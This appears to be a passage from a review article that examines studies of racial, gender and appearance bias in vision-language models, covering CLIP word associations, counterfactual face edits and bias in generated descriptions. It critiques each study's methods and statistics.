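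Some individual searches gave extreme results. More than half of OpenCLIP's 100 best matches for "homemaker" were Indian women, while an equal split among groups would have included about 7. Searching for "farmer" brought up Indian men, and "CEO" brought up White men.

For OpenCLIP, Hamidieh and colleagues also published the highest-scoring word in each category for each group. The scores are C-ASC values, in standard deviations. The table below sorts these words by class. It includes occupations under status and leaves out religion, politics and illness.

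| Group | Appearance | Character | Status | Crime, foreignness or savagery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | unattractive 0.31 | sassy 0.52, content 0.46, dumb 0.33 | attorney 0.87, redneck 0.72 | psychopath 0.32 |
| Black | young 0.19 | racist 0.40 | porter 0.48, ghetto 0.42, underrepresented 0.39, underprivileged 0.20, welfare-dependent 0.20 | felon 0.37, primitive 0.13 |
| Latino | overweight 0.19, obese 0.19 | naggy 0.16 | counselor 0.25, cheerleader 0.20 | undocumented 0.64, immigrant 0.28, gang-related 0.20 |
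| Middle Eastern | handsome 0.26 | ashamed 0.34 | historian 0.44 | terrorist 1.05, thug 0.36, barbaric 0.32, migrant 0.28 |
| East Asian | cute 0.58 | conformist 0.84, geek 0.48, smart 0.44 | pianist 0.50 | oriental 1.14, abnormal 0.40 |
| Men | handsome 1.19 | ambitious 0.53 | delivery man 0.95, rich 0.62 | terrorist 0.75, barbaric 0.43 |
| Women | pretty 0.68 | sassy 0.71, bossy 0.60 | princess 1.09, underrepresented 0.21 | abnormal 0.02 |

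Hamidieh and colleagues mention "fraud" and "tribal" for FairFace's Indian faces without giving scores, and they list no top words for its Southeast Asian faces.

### Looks against character

The models do not seem to give some groups words about looks in place of words about character. East Asian faces have both the highest appearance score of the five racial groups ("cute", 0.58) and the highest character score ("conformist", 0.84), and they also score 0.44 for "smart". Black and Latino faces have low scores for both appearance and character, except that Black faces score 0.40 for "racist". Middle Eastern faces are weakly associated with "handsome" (0.26) compared with "terrorist" (1.05).

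The top appearance word for White faces is "unattractive", which doesn't fit the supposed split either. This result may not hold for other pictures. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) found that, in faces from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, women's embeddings leaned towards those of attractive faces, and White women's leaned furthest.

The groups rank more clearly on words about social status. CLIP models attach "attorney" to White faces, and "porter", "underprivileged" and "welfare-dependent" to Black faces. But they also attach "redneck", an insult for poor rural White people, to White faces, and the ranking changes with the model. In OpenAI's original CLIP, East Asian faces stood out for "rich" and "ambitious".

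The gender rows are easier to interpret because there are only two groups, so each word's score for women is its score for men with the sign reversed. "Rich" scores 0.62 for men and −0.62 for women. The highest score for women in the education and wealth category is 0.21, for "underrepresented", so "smart", "educated", "elite" and "wealthy" score at most 0.21 for women. These scores are decent evidence that OpenCLIP links wealth with men.

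The table doesn't show that appearance words attach mainly to women, since the highest appearance score is men's, for "handsome". "Handsome", "pretty", "delivery man" and "princess" are gendered terms in English, so their scores partly reflect what they mean. "Attractive" or "stylish" would be a fairer test. Both are on the word list, but neither was the top word for any group in the table.

The clearest results are three separate stereotypes: Middle Eastern people as terrorists, East Asian people as foreign and conformist, and men as rich. They don't follow from a general rule about looks and character.

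### Why a top word depends on the list

A group's top word is the best match among the words the researchers chose. All 28 crime words on the printed list are unfavourable, so every group's top crime word had to be unfavourable. "Psychopath" for White faces means only that it matched them better than the other crime words, such as "thief" or "felon". In education and wealth, 5 of the 23 words are favourable ("educated", "elite", "rich", "smart" and "wealthy"), so picking words at random would give about four groups in five a word for disadvantage or inability. Four of the five racial groups got such a word, and only East Asian faces got a favourable one.

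Longer lists also tend to produce higher top scores. The list has 25 appearance words and more than five times as many occupations, so "attorney", at 0.87, was the highest of far more scores than "unattractive", at 0.31. The difference between the two scores is therefore weak evidence about whether White faces are tied more closely to rank than to looks.

A group's top word can score even higher for another group. "Jewish" is the highest-scoring religious word for White (0.59), Latino (0.16) and Middle Eastern faces (1.08). Comparing groups on words about looks and character would require every group's score for the same word, such as "beautiful" or "honest", but the published table gives only the top word for each group and category.

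Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that CLIP associates positive behaviour with men and negative behaviour with women. They base this on two words, "ambitious" for men and "bossy" for women, which scored highest out of more than 70 behaviour words. The conclusion might be right, but supporting it would require the average scores of all the favourable and unfavourable words.

The printed word list also doesn't quite match the one used to produce the results. It lacks at least eight of the words that scored highest for racial groups, including "oriental", "redneck" and "welfare-dependent". "Terrorist" scored highest for Middle Eastern faces in two categories, crime (1.05) and politics (1.11). The two scores differ perhaps because the categories used different captions.

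"Exotic" and "beautiful" are both on the printed list, under media stereotypes and appearance respectively, but the paper gives no scores for them. Assuming that the researchers scored every word on the list, neither word can have scored higher than the top word in its category. "Beautiful" therefore scored at most 0.19 for Black or Latino faces, 0.26 for Middle Eastern faces, 0.31 for White faces and 0.58 for East Asian faces. "Exotic" scored at most 0.28 for Latino faces, 0.32 for Middle Eastern faces, 0.42 for Black faces, 0.52 for White faces and 1.14 for East Asian faces. These limits rule out a strong link in OpenCLIP between "beautiful" and Black or Latino faces, but not between "exotic" and East Asian faces.

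Black and Latino faces have low scores in almost every category. Averaged over all ten categories in the published table, the top word scores 0.58 for East Asian faces, 0.54 for Middle Eastern, 0.50 for White, 0.27 for Black and 0.26 for Latino faces. The top political word for Black faces, "populist", scores −0.07, so every political word on the list matched Black faces less well than it matched everyone else. For almost every behaviour word, few of OpenCLIP's best matches were Black or Latino faces. Hamidieh and colleagues connect this with mechanistic dehumanisation, a term from psychology for viewing people as interchangeable and lacking agency.

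Another possible explanation is that OpenCLIP matches Black men's faces less well with any caption about a person, as Hausladen and colleagues found for the 2021 CLIP. All its scores for Black men would then be too low, including those for insults. Hamidieh and colleagues didn't subtract the score for a neutral caption, so their table can't separate the two explanations. Under either one, Black people are missing from the results that someone using an image search sees.

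### Later audits and newer models

Later audits cover more models but fewer words. In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared CLIP and OpenCLIP models of two sizes on FairFace and on PATA, a set of 4,934 pictures of people in scenes such as offices and laboratories. They used labels about crime, along with Hausladen and colleagues' adjectives for communion (such as "trustworthy") and agency (such as "powerful"). For each pair of groups, they measured the relative gap in how often a kind of label was the best match, then averaged the gaps over all pairs. If a crime label is the best match for 12% of one group's pictures and 8% of another's, the gap is 0.5.

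| Racial gap, lowest to highest over six models | Crime | Communion | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 1.30–5.28 | 0.22–0.40 | 0.05–0.59 |
| PATA | 0.69–4.64 | 0.19–0.39 | 0.10–0.14 |

Racial differences look far larger for crime labels than for character labels, partly because the same difference in percentage points produces a larger relative gap when a label is rare. In the larger CLIP model, 13% of FairFace portraits got a crime label and 55% got a negative communion label. A difference of 20 percentage points would give a relative gap of 4 between groups at 5% and 25%, but only 0.44 between groups at 45% and 65%. The relative gap also has no direction, so these figures can't show whether Black or White faces got crime labels more often.

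In *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, the same researchers, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), tested three models that accept captions in many languages. They tested them in ten languages and concluded that each had a stronger gender bias than its English-only counterpart. They describe 2.58 as one model's gender gap for crime in English, but two of their tables give 0.07 for that gap. One of those tables lists 2.58 under gender and agency, and the other lists it under race and crime. A later version of the study adds SigLIP 2, a successor to SigLIP, which many open generative models build on.

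In the broadest recent comparison, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models for reliance on misleading cues. Larger models did better at ordinary image recognition (a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and performance), but size made almost no difference on a test with several misleading cues at once (0.05). This is a reason not to assume that newer, larger models have lost the stereotypes of older ones. The study didn't cover adjectives, so the detailed scores for which words models attach to which groups still come from the 2024 audit of OpenCLIP.

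### Traits and countries

In *Cultural Awareness in Vision-Language Models*, Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025) tested nationality and character traits together in four models, ALIP, LACLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2. They sorted FairFace photographs into six racial groups, listed eight to ten countries for each, and wrote captions of the form "a smart person from Japan". The twelve traits included "smart", "honest", "successful", "lazy", "criminal" and "poor". For each trait, they recorded which country's caption matched most of a group's photographs.

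| Trait | OpenCLIP, East Asian faces | OpenCLIP, Latino faces | BLIP-2, South Asian faces | BLIP-2, Black faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | Myanmar 21% | Ecuador 31% | Bhutan 81% | Ethiopia 49% |
| Honest | Myanmar 28% | Ecuador 58% | Bhutan 83% | Ethiopia 71% |
| Successful | Myanmar 22% | Ecuador 29% | Bhutan 85% | Ethiopia 62% |
| Lazy | Philippines 18% | Paraguay 27% | Bhutan 99% | Ethiopia 72% |
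| Criminal | Philippines 16% | Ecuador 24% | Bhutan 86% | DR Congo 86% |

Madasu and colleagues interpret the results as positive and negative stereotypes about countries, but the same country often ranks first for both positive and negative traits. Bhutan ranked first for South Asian faces on eleven of the twelve traits. BLIP-2 matched 80% of Black faces with the Democratic Republic of Congo even when the caption contained no trait, compared with 86% for "criminal" and 91% for "hardworking". The written summary also overstates some results. In it, they write that BLIP-2 links all the negative traits of Black people to the Democratic Republic of Congo, but Ethiopia ranks first for "lazy" and "dangerous" in their tables.

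A more basic limit for this question is that every caption competing for a photograph contains the same trait. The test can therefore show which country best fits a "smart" Latino face, but not whether "smart" fits Latino faces better than White ones. Its main finding is that these models reduce a whole racial group to one or two countries, sometimes odd ones, which is a stereotype about origin and has little to do with character.

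### What found photographs leave open

FairFace pictures are cropped to the face, but they can still show a smile, a beard, make-up, glasses, the edge of a headscarf and the lighting. If these differ between the groups in the collection, a word can score higher for one group without the model responding to race. This weakens Hamidieh and colleagues' argument that any association must come from the model's own bias because the pictures contain only a face.

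Age, for example, could explain some of the differences between groups, because FairFace includes babies and people over 70 and the published scores pool all ages. If "cute" matched children one standard deviation better than adults, and 30% of one group's pictures showed children, compared with 15% of everyone else's, that group would score 0.15 for "cute" even if race made no difference. A gap of this size could account for most of the 0.19 that Black faces score for "young", but it is unlikely to explain a score of 1.14 for "oriental".

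In their markedness study, Wolfe and Caliskan accounted for labeled features by discarding photographs at random until the groups they compared were the same size, and repeating this 10,000 times. The method works for age because FairFace has age labels, but it can't be used for smiles, dress or lighting unless someone labels those too.

Facial expression matters most for comparisons of men and women. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) found that in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images and captions, software disproportionately classified men's faces as angry or disgusted and women's as happy. Differences by race were slight and varied with the software. A link between men and "aggressive" in web photographs could therefore come partly from angry expressions, but expression is a less likely explanation for the large racial scores.

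Busier pictures are even harder to interpret. In *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota (2025) shifted colours, blurred backgrounds and masked objects in test images, and found that even small changes altered the measured gender bias. This matters more for full scenes, like those in PATA, than for tightly cropped portraits.

The result that White faces came out as more American is based on standardised photographs, so differences between snapshots can't explain it. But the photographs covered only four racial groups, and the tests were about national identity.

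OpenCLIP may link "terrorist" to Middle Eastern men because it reacts to beards rather than perceived race. A search for the word would bring up Middle Eastern men either way, so the harm is less uncertain than the cause. But anyone trying to correct the model needs to know the cause, and photographs in which beards and perceived race go together can't show which it is. Separating the two requires pictures in which one changes and the other stays the same.

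## Controlled experiments that change one feature of the person

Counterfactual images are pictures that differ only in one feature of the person, such as a beard or perceived race. Experiments with these images have found that perceived race can change a model's judgments even when the clothes and background stay the same. Estimates of the size of this effect differ between experiments.

### Making and checking the pictures

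Hausladen and colleagues tested CLIP on a collection of generated faces they call CausalFace. Its makers used a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that turns a list of numbers into a face. Small changes to the numbers produce small changes in the face. The makers started with 100 random faces and adjusted each to get six people: an Asian, a Black and a White man, and an Asian, a Black and a White woman. The six share a background, clothing and facial proportions as far as possible. The makers then varied each person's age, smile, lighting and head position in steps, one at a time, which gave 30 pictures of each person and 18,000 in total.

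In 2023, Fraser and Kiritchenko used the image generator Midjourney to make matching pictures of whole scenes. They asked for a picture of, for example, a person cooking dinner, then for variations in which the cook was a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They repeated this until the four pictures matched closely.

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with 48 real photographs of people at work, eight for each of six occupations. A Google image editor redrew the face in each photograph to make ten versions, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. The researchers instructed the editor to leave the clothes, pose, expression and background unchanged.

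These pictures support causal claims because the researcher decides which face gets which feature. In found photographs, perceived race may go together with age, expression or dress. With counterfactual images, researchers can compare each face with its own altered version and average the differences:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[s(\text{face } i \text{ as Black})-s(\text{face } i \text{ as White})\big]$$

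Here *s* is the model's score for a word, and *n* is the number of starting faces. The invented scores below show how much the pairing helps.

| Score for "competent" | White version | Black version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 0.010 | 0.008 | −0.002 |
| Face 2 | −0.004 | −0.007 | −0.003 |
| Face 3 | 0.003 | 0.001 | −0.002 |

Scores differ by up to 0.015 between faces, several times the effect of race, so a comparison of a few unrelated Black and White people could easily miss the effect or show the opposite. The Black version scores lower in every pair. In CausalFace, too, switching to a different starting face changed CLIP's scores more than changing the race, gender, age, smile, lighting or pose of the same face.

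The method depends on each edit changing only the intended feature. For CausalFace, nine people rated each picture on each feature, and their average ratings showed no sign that the edits worked better for some groups than for others. Hausladen and colleagues still found small differences in brightness between the six groups.

Chen and colleagues measured how much each picture changed, and the average was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. The vision-language model GPT-4o recognised the intended race in 97.9% of the pictures checked. In 12.1% of the pictures, the expression differed from the one in most versions of the same photograph, although the instructions had ruled this out. Excluding these pictures barely changed the ranking of groups on the question that seemed most sensitive to expression, whom one would rather approach for directions.

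As another check, they flipped the photographs left to right, and the model's guess at the person's salary stayed the same for only 82% of them. Individual answers can change for reasons unrelated to race, so only averages over many pairs are informative.

### Can an edit change a person's race?

Race is a social category that involves ancestry, upbringing and how other people treat someone, as well as facial appearance. An image editor can alter only the appearance.

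A White man's face has many possible Black versions, and the editor produces only one of them, perhaps a stereotypical one. Hausladen and colleagues mention that CausalFace treats White people as one group, although Mediterranean and Scandinavian faces differ.

Even when everything else is kept fixed, the same hoodie or hairstyle can mean different things to viewers depending on who wears it. Hair is especially difficult because the new face may look implausible with the original hair, but changing the hair means the experiment no longer varies only the face. Chen and colleagues allowed changes to hairstyle and accessories where the picture needed them.

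The best reply is to limit the claim to how the model responds to the picture. A model that receives only a picture can react to race only through visible cues, which the edit changes. Running the model on both pictures shows whether its answer would have been different if the picture had looked different. The experiment doesn't need to establish what race is or what the person's life would have been like had they been of another race.

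I think this reply works for the narrow claim, but it does not justify calling the result the model's total racial bias.

The experiment measures only the effect of the particular cues that one editor changed. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results as disparities under a specific editing procedure. They also repeated one of their tests with other editors and got similar patterns, which makes it less likely that the results came from the way one editor depicts Black or Asian faces.

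Holding clothes and background constant also removes differences that affect results in real use. If a company's archive shows White employees in suits more often than Black employees, a search for "executive" will favour White people partly because of the suits. A counterfactual experiment excludes that effect, so the gap it measures can be smaller or larger than the one a user would see.

### CLIP's extreme scores for Black women

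Hausladen and colleagues scored the CausalFace pictures on eight dimensions from psychology, including warmth, competence, and positive and negative communion. To get the scores, they subtracted each face's match with a neutral caption. Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. As a face went from a frown to a smile, it generally matched favourable words better and unfavourable words less well.

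CLIP's scores for Black women depended unusually strongly on expression. With a frown, they had the lowest scores of the six groups on seven of the eight dimensions, including competence. With the broadest smile, they had the highest score for competence and the third highest for positive communion.

Frowning Black women scored lowest on seven dimensions, including negative communion, a dimension that covers dishonesty. CLIP therefore matched their faces less well with some insults as well as with compliments, so the pattern is not simply a hostile stereotype. Smiling lowered men's scores on negative communion, as one would expect, but raised those of Asian and Black women.

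As the faces got older, the competence scores of Black women fell steeply, those of White women fell less steeply, and those of men hardly changed. Black women's warmth scores were lowest in middle age, when White women's were highest.

The age patterns for Black women disappeared when Hausladen and colleagues repeated the analysis on adults in FairFace and UTKFace. The six groups also overlapped much more in these photographs. The researchers attribute this to differences in expression, lighting and pose, which add noise that hides the patterns.

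Averaging may also contribute. The CausalFace pictures that vary in age all have the same expression, while the photographs mix frowns and smiles. If CLIP gives Black women low scores when they frown and high scores when they smile, their average score in a mixed collection could fall near the middle, however many photographs it contains. That average would be accurate but would hide a large bias in both directions.

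CLIP may also be reacting to something peculiar to generated faces. Hausladen and colleagues compared CausalFace with the two photograph collections on six common measures, including WEAT and skew, and got similar values, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. They tested only one version of CLIP, and the 18,000 pictures come from only 100 starting faces. Their word lists contain no words about appearance.

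### Wealth, jobs and crime in matched scenes

Fraser and Kiritchenko's PAIRS collection contains 200 pictures, four for each of 50 scenes. They used it to test the early generative models LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4. Other researchers made SocialCounterfactuals, a larger collection based on the same principle, which has since been used to compare the texts that models write.

For 20 everyday scenes, such as riding a bus or pushing a pram, they asked five questions about status:

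- Is the person high-status or low-status?
- Is the person a college graduate or a high school dropout?
- Is the person wealthy or poor?
- Is the person the boss or the employee?
- Does the person live in the suburbs or the inner city?

They asked each question three times. With two genders, this gave 600 answers per race for each model. A high-status answer counted as 1, a low-status answer as −1, and a refusal or any other answer as 0.

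Three of the four models gave white people higher average scores, but the difference was statistically significant only in mPLUG-Owl and InstructBLIP. The most consistent gap was in where the person lived, with all four models placing white people in the suburbs more often. Three models also called white people wealthy more often. The questions about education and about bosses produced small, mixed differences.

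The 600 answers come from only 40 pictures per race, so they are weaker evidence than 600 independent answers would be. Refusals also lower the scores. MiniGPT-4 declined to choose in about 40% of the status questions, so its average for either race could hardly exceed 0.6, and any racial gap would look smaller than among the questions it answered.

Gender had a more consistent effect. In another 20 scenes, Fraser and Kiritchenko asked the models to choose between a job held mostly by men and one held mostly by women. All four chose the male-dominated job significantly more often for men. For example, they tended to label a man in a headset a system administrator and a woman in a headset a receptionist.

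Ten further scenes could show either a crime or something innocent, such as a person opening a window who might be a burglar or the homeowner. No model's answers differed significantly by race. But with only 60 answers per race, the result rules out only a very large difference. If about half of the answers named the crime, even a gap of 15 percentage points could be due to chance.

### Age, clothing and attractiveness

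More recent experiments compare race with other features of a person's appearance. Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, generated 500 faces and made about 50 edits to each, such as adding glasses, a tattoo or different clothes. They removed edits that were hard to see or didn't suit the face, which left 15,726 of about 25,000 pictures. Six open generative models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, made 25 forced choices about each picture, such as "honest" or "fraudulent" and "wealthy" or "poor".

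For each of the 25 choices, Kolli and colleagues calculated how often a model chose the favourable word for each group and took the standard deviation across the groups. They then averaged the 25 standard deviations.

| Feature | Number of groups | Average variation | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3 | 0.075 | 0.040–0.109 |
| Body type | 3 | 0.069 | 0.046–0.119 |
| Ethnicity | 5 | 0.038 | 0.026–0.053 |
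| Gender | 2 | 0.030 | 0.015–0.043 |

With two groups, the standard deviation is half the gap between them, so the figure for gender means that the models' share of favourable answers differed between the two genders by about 6 percentage points on average. The figure for ethnicity is harder to interpret because it could reflect small differences among all five groups, or four equal groups and a fifth almost 10 points away.

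The ethnicity comparison is also the least controlled. Kolli and colleagues edited glasses and clothes on the same face, but they compared ethnic groups using different faces, so chance adds to the variation between groups. If there were 100 faces per ethnic group and scores varied by 0.2 from face to face, chance alone would produce a figure of about 0.017 for ethnicity, compared with about 0.007 for gender. The ethnicity figure also averages over all 25 choices, so it can't show whether ethnicity affected "attractive" more than "honest".

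Changing the person's clothes affected the models' judgments more than any other edit. Worn or damaged clothes typically shifted the share of favourable answers by about 17 percentage points, and formal clothes by about 12. Part of this effect may come from how the pictures are framed, because the clothing pictures show the whole body while the others show only the head and shoulders.

On average, the edits raised the share of "stylish" answers by 24 percentage points and "wealthy" by 11, but barely changed "honest", "loyal" or "trustworthy". Models therefore seem to infer status from visible style much more readily than moral character. Differences in dress could explain part of a racial gap in status words.

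In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) changed attractiveness instead. They used photographs of 462 real people, all in the same clothing and with neutral expressions, before and after applying a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96% of the people more attractive with the filter and none less attractive. Seven open generative models then answered 91 questions about each picture, each with two possible answers.

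The filter significantly changed the answers to 83.8% of the questions on average. For pairs of favourable and unfavourable traits, such as "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy", the figure was 92.6%, and the change almost always favoured the filtered face. Psychologists call this the attractiveness halo effect. It links looks directly to character words, and it is the opposite of a pattern in which being seen as beautiful replaces being seen as capable or honest.

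Attractiveness helped women more than men in all seven models, and it tended to help Asian and Black people less than other groups. In three of the models, racial differences were smaller in the filtered pictures. Gulati and colleagues suggest that beauty filters make faces of different races look more alike. If so, the filter changed racial cues along with attractiveness, which is the same problem critics raise about editing race.

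Face shape affects the models' judgments even without a filter. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, by Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, reports 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o judged people's trustworthiness and competence from their facial features, and these judgments carried over to its predictions of murder and human trafficking and its hiring decisions. The other three models usually showed a stronger bias. In a news report on the research, *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, Dolan (2026) notes that facial structure provides no real information about character.

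Lehr and colleagues contrast this with the models' tendency not to endorse stereotypes about race and gender. That tendency might not protect every group equally, because the features that lead a model to judge a face untrustworthy could be more common in one racial group. That group would then get worse judgments even if the model never mentioned race.

### How large are the racial effects?

Chen and colleagues found the largest differences. They showed models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person seemed to earn more, which seemed better educated, and which would be more comfortable to approach. For each pair of race-gender groups, they calculated how far the models' choices were from an even split. A value of 0 means that each group was chosen half the time, and 0.5 means that one group was always chosen.

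| Average distance from an even split | Income | Education | Comfort approaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.434 | 0.423 | 0.176 |
| GPT-5 | 0.418 | 0.393 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.391 | 0.180 | 0.260 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.380 | 0.246 | 0.290 |

In Gemini 2.5 Pro, the favoured group won about 93% of the income comparisons. White men usually won and Black women usually lost. These results combine race and gender, so they don't measure the effect of race alone.

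They also exaggerate small preferences. A model that consistently rated one version as only slightly richer than the other would choose it every time and get the maximum value. The prompt also asked the models to imitate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgments were stereotypes, so a model that had learned the stereotypes but never applied them in its own answers could produce the same table. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to choose.

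Their questions about single pictures are closer to those in PAIRS and *StylisticBias*. When the models guessed a person's salary from a photograph, they guessed lower salaries for most non-White groups than for White people, but the size of the gap varied by model. In a third test, the models recommended salaries for job applicants based on a portrait and a short biography, and changing only the face changed the recommendation. Some models recommended much lower salaries for chief executives who weren't White, but in other occupations the racial gaps shrank or reversed, so an average over occupations would hide much of this variation.

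Controlling the pictures also had opposite effects in different experiments. In CausalFace, it revealed patterns that were invisible in ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues instead found larger racial differences in ordinary photographs when they compared Gemini's salary guesses for their edited pictures with its guesses for VisBias, a collection of uncontrolled photographs. They measured how far the guesses for each group departed from the overall distribution. For Black people the departure was 19.4 in VisBias and 3.9 in the edited pictures, and for Middle Eastern people it was 25.8 and 2.1. For education, however, the departures for both groups were larger in the edited pictures.

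These results are compatible. Differences in clothing and setting can add to a racial gap if they correlate with race in the collection, while differences in expression can obscure it. Using found photographs can therefore lead to overestimates or underestimates of how much the face itself affects a model's output, and no general correction can convert between these results and those of controlled experiments.

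Whether race matters more than gender also depends on the question. Kolli and colleagues found slightly more variation by ethnicity than by gender across their 25 choices. Gulati and colleagues found significant gender differences in 93.2% of their questions about gender-stereotyped jobs, but significant racial differences in only 35.7% of their questions about racially stereotyped jobs. Gulati and colleagues' race comparisons, like those in *StylisticBias*, used different people rather than edited versions of the same person. The share of significant results also doesn't measure how large the differences are.

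The experiments agree more closely about which judgments race affects. Gulati and colleagues found some of the clearest racial differences in questions about origin: the models were least likely to call White people immigrants or foreign, and most likely to do so for Indian people. Racial differences were also fairly consistent in the PAIRS questions about wealth and in the salary guesses that Chen and colleagues collected. But the differences in judgments of education were small and mixed in PAIRS, small in the results of Gulati and colleagues, and, in the single-picture tests by Chen and colleagues, less consistent than those for salary. Wealth and education are both measures of status, but a model that rates one group as richer doesn't necessarily rate it as better educated.

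## Descriptions and stories that models write about people in pictures

A model that writes freely about a picture can use any word, so its descriptions and stories may contain stereotypes nobody thought to test for. A forced choice between "wealthy" and "poor" can only reveal associations with those two words. Most of the free text is ordinary, though, so researchers need a way to find the few words that the model uses more often for one group than another.

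### Finding distinctive words

A common measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI). It compares how often a word occurs in texts about one group with how often it would occur there if the group made no difference:

$$\text{PMI}(w,D)=\log_2\frac{\text{share of the uses of } w \text{ that occur in texts about group } D}{\text{share of all the text that is about group } D}$$

Suppose texts about Black women make up one sixth of a collection but contain 60 of the 120 uses of "curvy". One sixth of 120 is 20, so the word occurs three times as often as expected, and its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58. A word that occurs as often as expected has a PMI of 0, and each additional point doubles the ratio of actual to expected uses.

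Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, subtracted a word's PMI in the texts about everyone else from its PMI in one group's texts. The result is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in the group's texts and its frequency in the rest. In the invented example, "curvy" appears 60 times in the sixth of the text about Black women and 60 times in the other five sixths, so it is five times as frequent in texts about Black women and scores log₂ 5, or 2.32. They kept words that scored above 1 (more than twice the frequency) and occurred at least 10 times in the group's texts.

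They needed the minimum because PMI is misleading for rare words. A word that occurs only once in the collection, in a text about a Black woman, has a PMI of log₂ 6, or 2.58, which is higher than the PMI of "curvy". Even with the minimum, the distinctive words for white men in one model included "whiteuiview" and "hardworkingboldsxaml", which aren't words. For GPT-4o, which supplied less text, the researchers lowered the minimum to 3. If a word occurs 19 times and its uses fall at random among 12 groups with equal amounts of text, it has about a one-in-five chance of making any given group's list.

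Log-odds with a prior deals with rare words better. It adds some imaginary uses of each word to both sets of texts, in proportion to how common the word is overall, and then divides the difference between the sets by its uncertainty:

$$z=\frac{\ln\dfrac{a+\alpha}{N_D+\alpha_0-a-\alpha}-\ln\dfrac{b+\alpha}{N_O+\alpha_0-b-\alpha}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{a+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{b+\alpha}}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the number of times the word appears in the group's texts and in all other texts, and *N_D* and *N_O* are the total number of words in each set. *α* is the number of imaginary uses of this word, and *α₀* is the total number of imaginary words. The table assumes 100,000 words about Black women, 500,000 about everyone else and 6,000 imaginary words.

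| Invented word | Uses, Black women | Uses, everyone else | PMI | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "curvy" | 60 | 60 | 1.58 | 8.6 |
| A word used once | 1 | 0 | 2.58 | 0.6 |

Researchers usually treat a *z*-score above 1.96 as significant, so "curvy" stays on the list and the chance difference drops out. *Marked Personas* (2023) applies this method to texts that language models wrote without seeing any pictures.

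### Scoring what the words mean

Someone still has to interpret a list of distinctive words. Another approach starts from a lexicon, a prepared list of words with known meanings, and counts how many of them each text contains. To measure competence, Howard and colleagues used dictionaries that psychologists had generated from seed words about ability and assertiveness, and divided the counts by the length of the text. Such counts ignore context, so "smart" in "she worries that she isn't smart" would count as a competence word.

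With valence ratings, human raters instead give each word a number, and the researcher then checks which groups models describe with words from either end of the scale. In one English list, the ratings run from −2.80 for "racist" to 2.58 for "honest".

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely a whole text is to be offensive. Howard and colleagues used one called Perspective, which gives scores from 0 to 1. For each set of matched pictures, they subtracted the lowest score from the highest and called the difference MaxToxicity. Even an unbiased model almost never gets a 0, because texts vary by chance. The difference also grows with the number of pictures in the set. If chance scores followed a bell curve, the expected difference would be about 3.3 standard deviations for 12 pictures and 4.1 for 30, so comparisons between sets of different sizes are unreliable.

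Three of the researchers checked Perspective against their own judgments of 50 texts. Agreement among the four raters (three people and the classifier) was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It fell to 0.72 for 50 texts that explicitly described the person as Black. Perspective had flagged harmless sentences, such as one about a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster.

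### 57 million responses

Howard and colleagues applied these measures to SocialCounterfactuals, a collection of about 171,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The pictures are grouped into sets, each showing one occupation in nearly identical scenes. The largest part has 7,936 sets of 12 pictures, one for each combination of six racial groups and two genders. The other parts combine race or gender with being young, old, skinny, obese or tattooed.

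Five open models (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA, InstructBLIP and LLaVA-Gemma) produced more than 57 million responses. GPT-4o produced another 78,000 for each of the five main prompts, which were requests for a detailed description, a backstory, a self-description in the person's voice, five keywords for the person's characteristics, and five keywords for their personality.

Most of the texts portrayed people of different races and genders neutrally, and the offensive ones were concentrated in a small share of cases. The average MaxToxicity for the race and gender sets was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model and prompt. Pictures of Black people made up a sixth of the generated pictures but accounted for 40% to 50% of the most toxic texts. Some of this excess may come from Perspective's difficulty with texts that mention Blackness. The open models' most toxic responses to the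 photographs in PATA were also mostly about Black people.

The researchers also replaced each picture with a sentence naming the person's attributes and occupation, and gave that sentence to the language model each open model was built on. The MaxToxicity scores of the open models and their underlying language models had correlations between 0.50 and 0.77, so part of the problem probably predates any training on pictures.

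When asked for numbers, the models rarely distinguished between races. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 rated the competence of all 12 race and gender groups between 7.84 and 7.95 out of 10. BakLLaVA's ratings varied more, but against the usual stereotype, with Black men averaging the highest at 8.41 and white men the lowest at 6.75. Salaries were an exception, as all four models that gave usable answers offered Indian women less than average. The larger LLaVA-1.5 offered Indian women and men about $26,000, compared with $42,000 for white women. Body type had a more consistent effect than race, and obese people usually got worse ratings.

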